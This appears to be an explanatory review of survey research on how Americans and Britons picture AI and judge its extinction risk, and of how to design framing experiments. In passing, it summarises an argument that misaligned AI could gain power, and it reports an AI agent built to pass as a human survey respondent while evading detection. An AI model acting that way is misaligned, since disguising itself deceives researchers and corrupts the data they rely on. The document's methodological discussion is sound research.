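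None of the 20 groups is about catastrophe, but some people did mention one. In the "god" group, one person described AI as the biggest threat to our existence after nuclear proliferation. In the "folklore" group, another compared it to a golem that will turn on its creator. The "future shaper" group included a runaway train that might crash into our towns, alongside the light bulb. The clustering sorted answers by image, which scattered these fears across groups, so the percentages can't show how many people had them. A person reading the same answers could count the ones that mention danger. The question also made such answers less likely because it asked how AI works, not what it might do, so even someone terrified of AI could answer that it is like a very fast library.

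Cheng and colleagues also measured how human the metaphors made AI seem. A language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is the more natural sentence. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while computers and search engines became less so. (The paper's text says that mirrors became less common too, but its table has them rising.)

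The rise is relative, and amounts to about 7 percentage points because the share was somewhere between 20 and 30 per cent. Each month's participants were different people, and the proportion who were white fell from 74 per cent in the first month to 63 per cent in the last. Participants of colour gave more human-like metaphors, so this change could have contributed to the rise, but probably not much. Even if the two groups had differed by 20 points, an 11-point change in the mix would have moved the average by only about 2 points.

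The results on warmth are harder to interpret. The researchers scored each metaphor by how close its wording was to words that people associate with friendliness or coldness. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent, but this was a change of only a few hundredths on a scale from −1 to 1, because the averages were near 0.1. One metaphor that scored as warm compared AI to a loving dog that might suddenly bite. The rise may partly mean that more people compared AI to living things, whether or not they trusted AI.

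Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Women and non-binary participants were more likely to mention robots and genies, while men more often mentioned teachers, search engines and computers. Participants of colour trusted AI more than white participants did and more often chose genies and gods. Older participants also trusted AI more than younger ones, and those over 38 were more likely to call it a friend. The age result may not apply to older Americans in general. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but its average age was under 38 and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. In no month were more than 3 per cent of participants 65 or older, compared with roughly a fifth of American adults. Older people who take paid surveys online are also probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age.

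The metaphors helped predict people's attitudes to AI. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15 per cent, and adding scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 per cent. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 10, 13 and 18 per cent. Cheng and colleagues say that the metaphors and scores "strongly predict" trust and adoption, but demographics, date and AI use account for more than half of the explained variation. People who called AI a thief were notably distrustful, and those who called it a brain or a god were more trusting than average. It is unclear whether the image causes the distrust or results from it. The participants also wrote their metaphors before answering the trust questions, so having just called AI a thief may have made some of them answer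 more harshly.

### The first thing that comes to mind

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, used a simpler question and a better sample. In February 2026 they asked 5,119 US adults, chosen to represent the adult population, for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Earlier Pew surveys had told people that AI was designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped that description in 2026, so people had no definition to work from (Pew Research Center, 2026).

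| Share of US adults, February 2026 | First type of AI named |
|---|---|
| 29% | Chatbots |
| 8% | Robots and science fiction |
| 7% | Images and videos |
| 6% | Generative AI and large language models |
| 4% each | Internet and technology generally; negative views of AI |
| 3% | Search engines |
| 2% each | Virtual assistants; news and information; social media |
| 1% each | Work and jobs; writing and editing; medical and health care; customer service assistants; telemarketing, robocalls and ads; scams, fraud and impersonation; tech companies |
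| Under 0.5% each | AI agents; driverless cars; education and schoolwork |
| 16% | Other |
| 8% | No answer |

At least 35 per cent of people thought first of a chatbot or of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Only 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. But a quarter of the sample is in the last two rows, and a different coding scheme might have moved some of the "other" answers into the named categories.

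People whose first association with AI is mild may still have strong opinions about it. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected a positive one, but only 4 per cent had answered the first question with a negative view. Most people took that question as a request to name a kind of technology, and an answer such as "ChatGPT" doesn't show whether the person likes it, fears it or has ever used it.

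The polling company YouGov reported in *There has been a 10pt increase …* (2023) that 17 per cent of Britons said their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52 per cent thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs. Britons seem to have thought of disaster more often than the people Pew surveyed, but this doesn't show that they are gloomier, because YouGov was interested in the consequences people thought of and Pew in the technology.

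### Naming a danger and picking it from a list

To learn which dangers come to mind, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events, in order of probability, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". In its first studies, about 7 per cent of American respondents (in December 2022) and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents included AI. The two samples total only 500 people, according to the Observatory's *Paper summary*, so the difference between the countries could be chance.

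YouGov's 2023 poll of Britons instead offered a list of possible causes of extinction and let people pick up to three. About 17 per cent picked "robots/artificial intelligence". That is more than double the share who named AI without a list, but the list may not explain all of the difference, because the polls also took place at different times and in different countries. When YouGov used its list in February 2022, only 7 per cent of Britons chose AI.

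A fairer comparison uses British respondents for both formats. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It weighted the answers to match the population.

| Cause of extinction | Written in freely, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
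| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the open 2024 survey filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each from a list. Other things being equal, this should have lowered every figure on the list, as it did for climate change and pandemics. AI rose instead, from about 3 in every 100 mentions in the open survey to 8 or 9 on the list. Nuclear war was also higher on the list, partly because many people in the open survey just wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities coded separately.

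Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for AI's higher figure. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list reassures them that it's an acceptable answer. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but an interviewer could ask people who left AI out whether it had crossed their minds. A third possibility is that people given a list choose things they have barely considered. Britons picked "the bees dying out" about as often as AI in 2023, and it is hard to believe that a sixth of the country would have named bees unprompted. The date may also matter, since YouGov's poll came shortly after a public warning about extinction from AI had made headlines.

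Both the 9 and the 17 per cent can be right because they measure different things. Free listing mostly measures salience, or how readily a danger comes to mind. With a list, people don't have to remember the dangers, so their choices come closer to showing which ones they find most plausible once they consider them. But neither format shows how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent each from nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and at 4 per cent from AI, will leave AI out in both formats. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may still write AI in the third space because they have to write something.

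People can therefore worry considerably about AI even when it is not salient to them. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 per cent, though the most common answer was around 1 per cent. When YouGov asked Americans directly in 2023, 19 per cent were very concerned that AI would end the human race and another 27 per cent were somewhat concerned. People could express that concern without ranking AI above nuclear war.

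A smaller share of people picked AI from a list in one poll than named it unprompted in two others, but the samples differed too much to show which format gives higher figures. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 US adult citizens, 16 per cent picked AI from a list. That December, 24 per cent of the Observatory's American respondents named it unprompted, and 34 per cent did in a 2026 survey. YouGov weighted its sample to match adult citizens, while the Observatory used only 300 people from Prolific each time. Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, calls the Observatory's method rough and says some participants did not take every question seriously.

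The Observatory labels people "aware" of the risk if they list AI and "unaware" if they don't. This infers more than the evidence supports. A person who has read several books about extinction from AI and found them unconvincing would leave AI off her list, and the Observatory would record her as unaware.

### Why some people rejected the warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that made headlines. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also from 2023, asked 1,101 new respondents from Prolific whether they agreed and why. It coded the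 explanations of only the 342 who disagreed.

| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is incapable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

One explanation could count towards several themes. The percentages are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement, not of the public. The 8.8 per cent who said that AI would stay under control were about 30 people, or less than 3 per cent of everyone who took the survey. The share of the public who believe it could be much higher, since some people who agreed with the statement may also expect humans to stay in control, but nobody counted them. The coders also recorded only what people said outright. They didn't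 count "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial of extinction, so 23.4 per cent is probably a low estimate even among those who disagreed.

The question was open, but respondents answered it after reading a message that framed the issue. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. Some of them might have supported action on AI if the statement hadn't mentioned other dangers. But the wording doesn't explain everyone who put other priorities first, because many named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among younger respondents, 43.3 per cent raised other priorities, compared with 27.8 per cent of older ones.

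People who said that AI was not yet a threat were often judging it by the products they knew. One pointed out that Siri could not reliably take dictation. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that this still hadn't happened 39 years later. Few explained why a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention now. They may have assumed that AI would improve slowly or that there would be time to respond. If so, those assumptions, which the short written answers didn't reveal, are where they differ from people who signed the statement.

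The objections about control and capability also came from beliefs about what AI is. Some respondents argued that AI only does what people program it to do, and one asked why nobody could simply switch the computer off. Others said that AI has no consciousness or emotions and so no reason to take over. Similarly, hearing that AI isn't conscious seemed to calm people in FrameWorks' discussion groups. Only two respondents mentioned that AI has no physical body.

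Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people may have come up with these reasons afterwards. A larger limitation is that the researchers did not code the comments from people who agreed, which mostly repeated that AI was risky. A majority of Americans supported the statement, but the survey doesn't show what danger they had in mind.

### Common and rare pictures

The picture of AI that recurs most often is a tool that answers questions or does tasks for its user. It was common in the metaphors from 2023 and 2024, among Second Raven's respondents in October 2025 and in Pew's results from February 2026. Robots were less common, at 8 per cent of both the metaphors and Pew's first associations. Those two figures come from different questions, so their match doesn't show that the share has held steady.

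People mention AI that acts on its own much less often. Fewer than one in 200 of Pew's respondents thought first of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers mention growth beyond human control in describing only one of the 20 metaphors, "lifeform". It accounted for 2 per cent of answers, many of them about harmless plants. People rarely mention deliberate misuse either. Only 1 per cent of Pew's respondents named scams, fraud or impersonation. Researchers think loss of control and misuse are two of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but a pollster who asks about "the risks of AI" can't assume that people have either in mind.

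Pew recorded only one answer per person, so someone who said "ChatGPT" might have said "the Terminator" if asked for a second.

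## How do researchers tell whether a frame changed an answer?

Second Raven found that people who had considered AI's effects on society judged AI more harshly than others did, but its data couldn't show whether they had considered those effects before or after forming that judgment. To find out, researchers need an experiment in which they give a frame to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

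### The parts of an experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether an article about AI escaping human control makes people think extinction is more likely. If people choose whether to read it, those who do will probably have been more worried to begin with. With random assignment, a computer decides by chance who reads it. Before anyone reads the article, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

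The control group doesn't read the article, so its answers show how opinions would have changed anyway, for instance because of the day's news or because people thought about the question again. Comparing two messages doesn't replace a control group. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated an experiment in which some people read that genetically modified organisms prevent blindness and others read that their health effects are uncertain. In one sample, the first group ended up 16 points more supportive on a 100-point scale. Because everyone read a message for or against, the gap could come mostly from reassurance, mostly from alarm or equally from both.

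Researchers should also choose the outcome before they see any data. They could compare the average estimate of extinction risk, the median, or the share of people who put the risk above 10 per cent, and could do each separately for men, women, young and old. If a message has no effect and they make 20 comparisons, on average one will still pass the usual test for a real effect. Many researchers therefore preregister their studies, which means filing a dated plan of what they will measure and how. They can still depart from the plan if they say so. Jordan and colleagues replaced one planned analysis with a simpler one and told readers why.

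### How large is the difference?

The simplest measure is the difference in means:

effect = average answer of the readers − average answer of the controls

If researchers also asked everyone before the message, they can subtract the change in the control group from the change among the readers:

effect = (readers after − readers before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose the readers' average estimate of extinction risk rises from 20 to 26 per cent, while the controls' rises from 21 to 23. The difference in means afterwards is 3 points. Subtracting the controls' rise from the readers' gives 4 points (6 − 2) rather than 3, because the readers started a point lower. Someone who looked only at the readers would report 6 points, 2 of which would have happened without the article.

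A change of 4 points on a percentage scale is hard to compare with half a step on a seven-point scale of worry. Researchers therefore often report a standardised difference, known as Cohen's d:

d = difference in means ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it is 25 points, dividing a 4-point effect by it gives a d of 0.16. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of people's *changes*, which is usually smaller because most people stay near their first answer. If that is 16 points, the same effect becomes a d of 0.25, so readers need to know which standard deviation a study used.

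### How many people does it take?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, and count an effect as detected when it is "statistically significant", meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. For these standards, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, suggests a rule that is easy to remember:

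n ≈ 16 ÷ d² people in each group

The 16 comes from how much averages vary by chance. With n people in each group and answers measured in standard deviations, the typical error in the difference between the groups, called its standard error, is √(2/n). To be significant, a difference must be about 2 standard errors from zero. To get a significant result 80 per cent of the time, the true effect, d, must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.84 in total. Setting d equal to 2.84 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives about 16 ÷ d².

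| Effect (d) | In points, if the standard deviation is 25 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | about 17,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A study that is too small will usually miss a real effect, and when it does find one, it will exaggerate its size. Suppose a message has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations and each group has 45 people. The standard error is 0.21, so a result is significant only if it reaches about 0.41, which is about four times the true effect.

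Researchers can measure a frame's effect more precisely if they ask people the question both before and after the message, because they can then account for how much people already differed. Jordan and colleagues compared this design with asking only afterwards, in experiments where separate groups read different things. Asking beforehand as well reduced the standard error by 31 to 48 per cent, but it also made effects about a fifth smaller. With a typical reduction of 41 per cent in the standard error, detecting a true effect of 0.2 would take about 220 people per group instead of 400, even after allowing for the smaller effect.

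### Why the best of many messages disappoints

Campaigners often want to know which of many messages works best. If they test ten useless messages against a control group, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The actual figure is somewhat lower because the tests share a control group, which makes their results correlated.

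Even when every message works, the one that scores highest will look more effective than it is. Suppose ten messages are equally effective, 45 people read each one, and people's changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each message's average then has a standard error of about 3 points, and the highest of the ten averages will typically be about 4.6 points above the true value by chance. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), who study experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that it is most harmful when tests have low power.

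Messages may differ very little in their true effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In the set of elections where the advertisements varied most, their true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, or 0.03 in standardised terms. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as using a negative tone or provoking anger, did little to predict which ones worked. The article's errata correct some of its numbers but none of its conclusions. People may have firmer views about candidates than about AI, so messages about AI could differ more. But if the differences were similarly small, a few hundred people spread over ten messages would be far too few to rank them.

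The simplest remedy is to test the winning message again on new people. Researchers can also split one sample, choose the winner using one half and estimate its effect using the other. In cross-fitting, they then swap the halves and average the results. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting corrected the exaggeration best when the messages were about equally good, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one was clearly better than the rest.

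Mudd and colleagues favour shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of them all, and pulls noisier estimates harder. In its simplest form, if true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, shrinkage reduces a message's apparent lead to a tenth of its size (1² ÷ (1² + 3²)), so a lead of 4.6 points becomes about half a point. FrameWorks' rankings need the same caution, because it spread 7,867 people over 32 messages and a control condition, or roughly 240 readers per message.

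### A small poll with several lessons

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to learn which arguments about AI risk persuade the American public. Four polls surveyed about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. The post calls this a "small and scrappy poll" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The results are still useful because several puzzled the people who ran it.

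Participants first supposed that people build very advanced AI and estimated the chance that humanity would then "go extinct or be substantially disempowered" because of it. They then read one of eleven arguments, said what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. The average estimate was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent. Both figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and are conditional on humanity developing very advanced AI.

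AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the ten real arguments. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own but fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are competent enough to gain power, and they shape the future to fit their goals instead of ours.

#### Counterarguments and the direction of change

At first, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 80 polls.

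AI Impacts concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall, and estimates did rise overall when it removed them. But it removed them between polls, so people weren't randomly assigned to see them or not. A firmer test would show the counterarguments to a random half of each argument's readers. Otherwise, a researcher who meant to test an argument for AI risk might be measuring the combined effect of the argument and its counterarguments.

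#### A rise that could be chance

In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. The average for the real arguments rose by about 1.3 points. Among 500 people, those percentages mean that roughly 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a gap that large would appear about 6 or 7 per cent of the time, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

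The poll was much too small to rank the arguments. About 45 people read each one, so a comparison between two arguments could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger (4 ÷ √45). If estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 15 points, or perhaps 9 after adjusting for people's first answers. Both are many times the average rise.

AI Impacts noticed that the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents came next. This ordering is reasonable to test in a larger study, but it could easily be due to chance.

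#### The music argument

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5.

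AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. A less gloomy explanation is that people answered the question literally. The claim that AI will change music is plausible, and someone can find it compelling without seeing it as a threat. Either way, asking people whether a message is good doesn't show whether it changes their beliefs.

The dummy message about music serves as a control. Its readers still see a heading about threats to humanity, answer the same question twice and have time to reconsider, and any of these could change their answers. Subtracting the change among these readers from the change among readers of a real argument leaves the effect of the argument itself, although 45 people are too few to measure it well.

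#### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Participants gave their estimates by typing in a box, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25 per cent. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. Someone who chose 37 per cent and wants to repeat it may land on 34 or 41, which the researcher will record as a change of mind.

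Oddly, people switched buttons about as often as they changed the number in the box. Each button covered a wide range, so people had to change their estimate quite a lot to switch, and the buttons should have hidden many small changes. People who used buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who co-ran the poll, suggested that buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

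Researchers should use the same response format for everyone they compare, before and after the message, and decide in advance how to turn ranges into numbers. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25 per cent is about 11 (the square root of 5 × 25), while the midpoint is 15. A person who moves from the 1–5 per cent button to the 5–25 per cent button gains about 9 percentage points by the first method and 12 by the second.

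#### An expert figure that lowered estimates

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which surprised the pollsters because people often use it in public to justify concern. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post pointed out that the example in this argument of the probability experts assign to extinction was 5 per cent. Half the participants had started at 11 per cent or higher, so those who trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimates.

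This could also be anchoring, where a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. To separate the two, researchers could show some people the same 5 per cent in an unrelated sentence and others the experts' view with no number. They should also check whether people who started below 5 per cent moved up, because if a message draws everyone towards the same figure, increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

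### What else could change the answers?

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help, which researchers call a demand effect. The purpose is easy to guess when a question about AI risk immediately follows an argument about it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. On average, this didn't change the results. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis only occasionally had an effect.

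*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's less comforting suggestion that people fail to help the researcher because they haven't taken in what the researcher wants. But *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

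The usual precautions are to hide the study's purpose among unrelated questions and to give the control group a message that would prompt the same guess about that purpose. If doubts remain, researchers can press some participants towards a higher answer and others towards a lower one, a method described in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017). The gap between these groups gives an idea of how far a wish to please could have shifted the original result.

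Asking the same question twice creates a different problem, because people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or start thinking about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found in six studies that asking twice generally gave the same results as asking once. But Jordan and colleagues studied 13,163 people and found the one-fifth reduction mentioned above. In one sample, learning how little the United States spends on foreign aid raised support by 11 points when the researchers asked only afterwards, but by 7 when they had also asked before.

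Putting other questions between the two measurements didn't help. The effect was, if anything, slightly smaller when the measurements were further apart. A better precaution is to ask a random part of the sample only after the message, so researchers can see whether the first question mattered. They can't just skip the first question and ask people whether the message changed their minds. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, half of the people whose answers had changed said their view was the same, and another 11 per cent reported a change in the wrong direction.

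Inattentive respondents usually make effects look smaller. If a message raises its readers' estimates by 5 points but a fifth of the group skips it, the group's average rises by only 4. Careless answers also add noise. One participant in the AI Impacts poll rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered an estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

Researchers commonly include questions that anyone paying attention will get right. Jordan and colleagues used six, and excluded people who failed two or more. In samples of broadly similar size, this removed 38 people recruited through Prolific and 681 recruited through another company, Lucid. Such checks should come before the message. If researchers remove people who seem bored by the message, they may keep only the most interested readers and compare them with an ordinary control group, which undoes the random assignment. The same thing happens if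 a frightening article makes people quit the survey.

Some online respondents are a more serious problem than inattentive ones. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence of a global trade in filling out surveys for money, sometimes by people who barely speak the language. It also describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that answered like a person and evaded detection. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a newer study found chatbots had not yet done so, although two of the study's authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants.

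The hardest problem to fix afterwards is that two messages differed in more than the frame. Suppose an article about extinction quotes a famous scientist and runs to 600 words, while an article about jobs quotes nobody and runs to 200. If the first worries people more, the reason could be the subject, the scientist or the length. Researchers can keep the source, length and tone the same and change only the emphasis. They can also write several articles for each frame, so that a single vivid sentence is less likely to cause the result.

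### Belief, worry and action

An experiment can also mislead if it measures a different outcome from the one people care about. A message may raise someone's estimate of extinction risk without changing their views on regulation, or the reverse, so researchers need to ask about each outcome separately.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next 100 years? |
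| Worry | How worried are you that this will happen? |
| Priority | Should governments give this more attention than pandemics, less, or the same? |
| Policy support | Would you support a law requiring safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems? |
| Willingness to act | Would you write to your representative about this? |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may still call it a top priority, because everyone would die. Another may say 30 per cent and give it low priority, because she thinks nothing can be done. Someone else may support safety tests because they worry about fraud or faulty products, without having thought about extinction.

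*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures some of these ideas separately. Before its experiment, respondents used seven-point scales to say whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it "requires regulation". Someone who finds AI unpredictable but doesn't expect it to do harm can say so. But the first question puts opportunity at one end of the scale and risk at the other, so a person who expects both great benefits and great dangers has to choose a point near the middle.

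Willingness to act is especially easy to overstate, because saying yes doesn't commit participants to anything. Researchers can get closer to behaviour by inviting participants to sign a real petition or donate part of their payment, and counting how many do.

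## How much of the public's stated fear of AI depends on the wording and the scale?

People can change their estimates of AI risk enormously without hearing any new argument about AI. The most extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In 2022 it asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of several catastrophes, so it could compare their answers with those from a forecasting tournament it was running. The graduates came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI.

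Their median estimate was 2 per cent for AI causing human extinction by 2100, and 5 per cent for extinction from any cause. FRI then went back to the same group with another version of the question. This time it first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including:

- a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million)

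Respondents then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The estimate for AI fell by only 2 percentage points, but the ratio between the two estimates matters more for weighing costs against benefits. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A cost-benefit analysis could therefore justify almost any precaution using the first estimate, but hardly any using the second.

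The median for AI changed much less as a proportion of the median for all causes, from 40 per cent in the first survey to 50 per cent in the second. People may have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other threats without a steady sense of how large any of them is.

### The scale or the examples?

FRI introduced a new scale and examples at the same time, so its result can't show which of them lowered the estimates. The scale could have lowered them because a percentage box encourages whole numbers between 0 and 100, while people usually hear the odds of lotteries and freak accidents as "1 in X". The examples could have lowered them by teaching people how unlikely rare events are or by anchoring them to very small numbers. Some of the change may also have come from people reconsidering, since the same people answered twice.

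An experiment could separate the scale from the examples by randomly assigning new respondents to four groups. FRI's surveys correspond to two of them.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | ? |
| Answer as "1 in X" | ? | 1 in 30 million |

If the examples alone were responsible, people who saw them and answered in percentages would say about 0.000003 per cent, and people who answered "1 in X" without them would stay near 1 in 50. If the scale alone was responsible, the results would be the other way round. If the scale and the examples each divided the estimate by the same factor, about 775 (the square root of 600,000), both untested groups would give estimates of about 1 in 39,000. If both groups stayed near 2 per cent, the scale and the examples would have this effect only together.

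The experiment could be small. Researchers would compare answers on a scale of powers of ten, so that a few high estimates don't dominate the comparison. If the standard deviation within each group were three powers of ten, a thousandfold effect would equal one standard deviation, and by Lehr's rule 16 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a tenfold effect would take 144 per group. The main complication is that people can answer "0 per cent" but can't express zero as "1 in X", so the researchers would need to decide in advance how to handle zeros.

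A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested showing one group the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 per cent. Another group would see odds for ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the second group's estimates stayed high, the "1 in X" scale alone could not explain the institute's result.

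In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says the institute surveyed the public again without the lowest example numbers. Several respondents then chose the lowest number they could see. This looks like anchoring, but Karger points out that they may only have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

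### When a number means "very unlikely"

If Karger's second reading is right, "1 per cent" and "1 in 30 million" could express the same belief. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but far-fetched would choose a number near the bottom of whatever scale they are given, which on a percentage scale is 0 or 1. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in the chance of human extinction within 100 years. Twenty per cent wrote 0 and 12 per cent wrote 1, but only 4 per cent wrote anything in between, although that range includes every probability from just under 1 in 100 down to 1 in a billion.

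People can also use high numbers to express low concern, so a reader who saw only the number would take them for pessimists. Karger recalls that an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then gave about 15 per cent.

Examples can help people estimate risks whose size is known. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison was useful because lightning and stings are similar kinds of accident. Lightning is a much weaker guide to the risk from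 AI, so FRI's examples may have given people a better feel for small probabilities without giving them better grounds for estimating that risk.

People can also misread the "1 in X" scale. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people understand statistics, warns against comparing risks in this form. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes the same mistake will type a larger X to express a greater fear. For chances below 1 per cent, the review recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 people in every 10,000, and suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by converting each answer ("You said 1 in 1,000, which is 0.1 per cent") and letting the respondent correct it.

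Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, sets out FRI's plans for studying how people estimate small probabilities. People usually treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, so asking changes the answer. FRI planned to ask people whether a risk was higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning, which is easier than inventing a number. It also began an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on improving forecasts of low and medium probabilities. Researchers can score people's accuracy on questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning, and then use the best method for questions without them. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours, a few hundred people had taken part and some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but he did not yet know whether that result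 would hold up.

#### Why the median can jump

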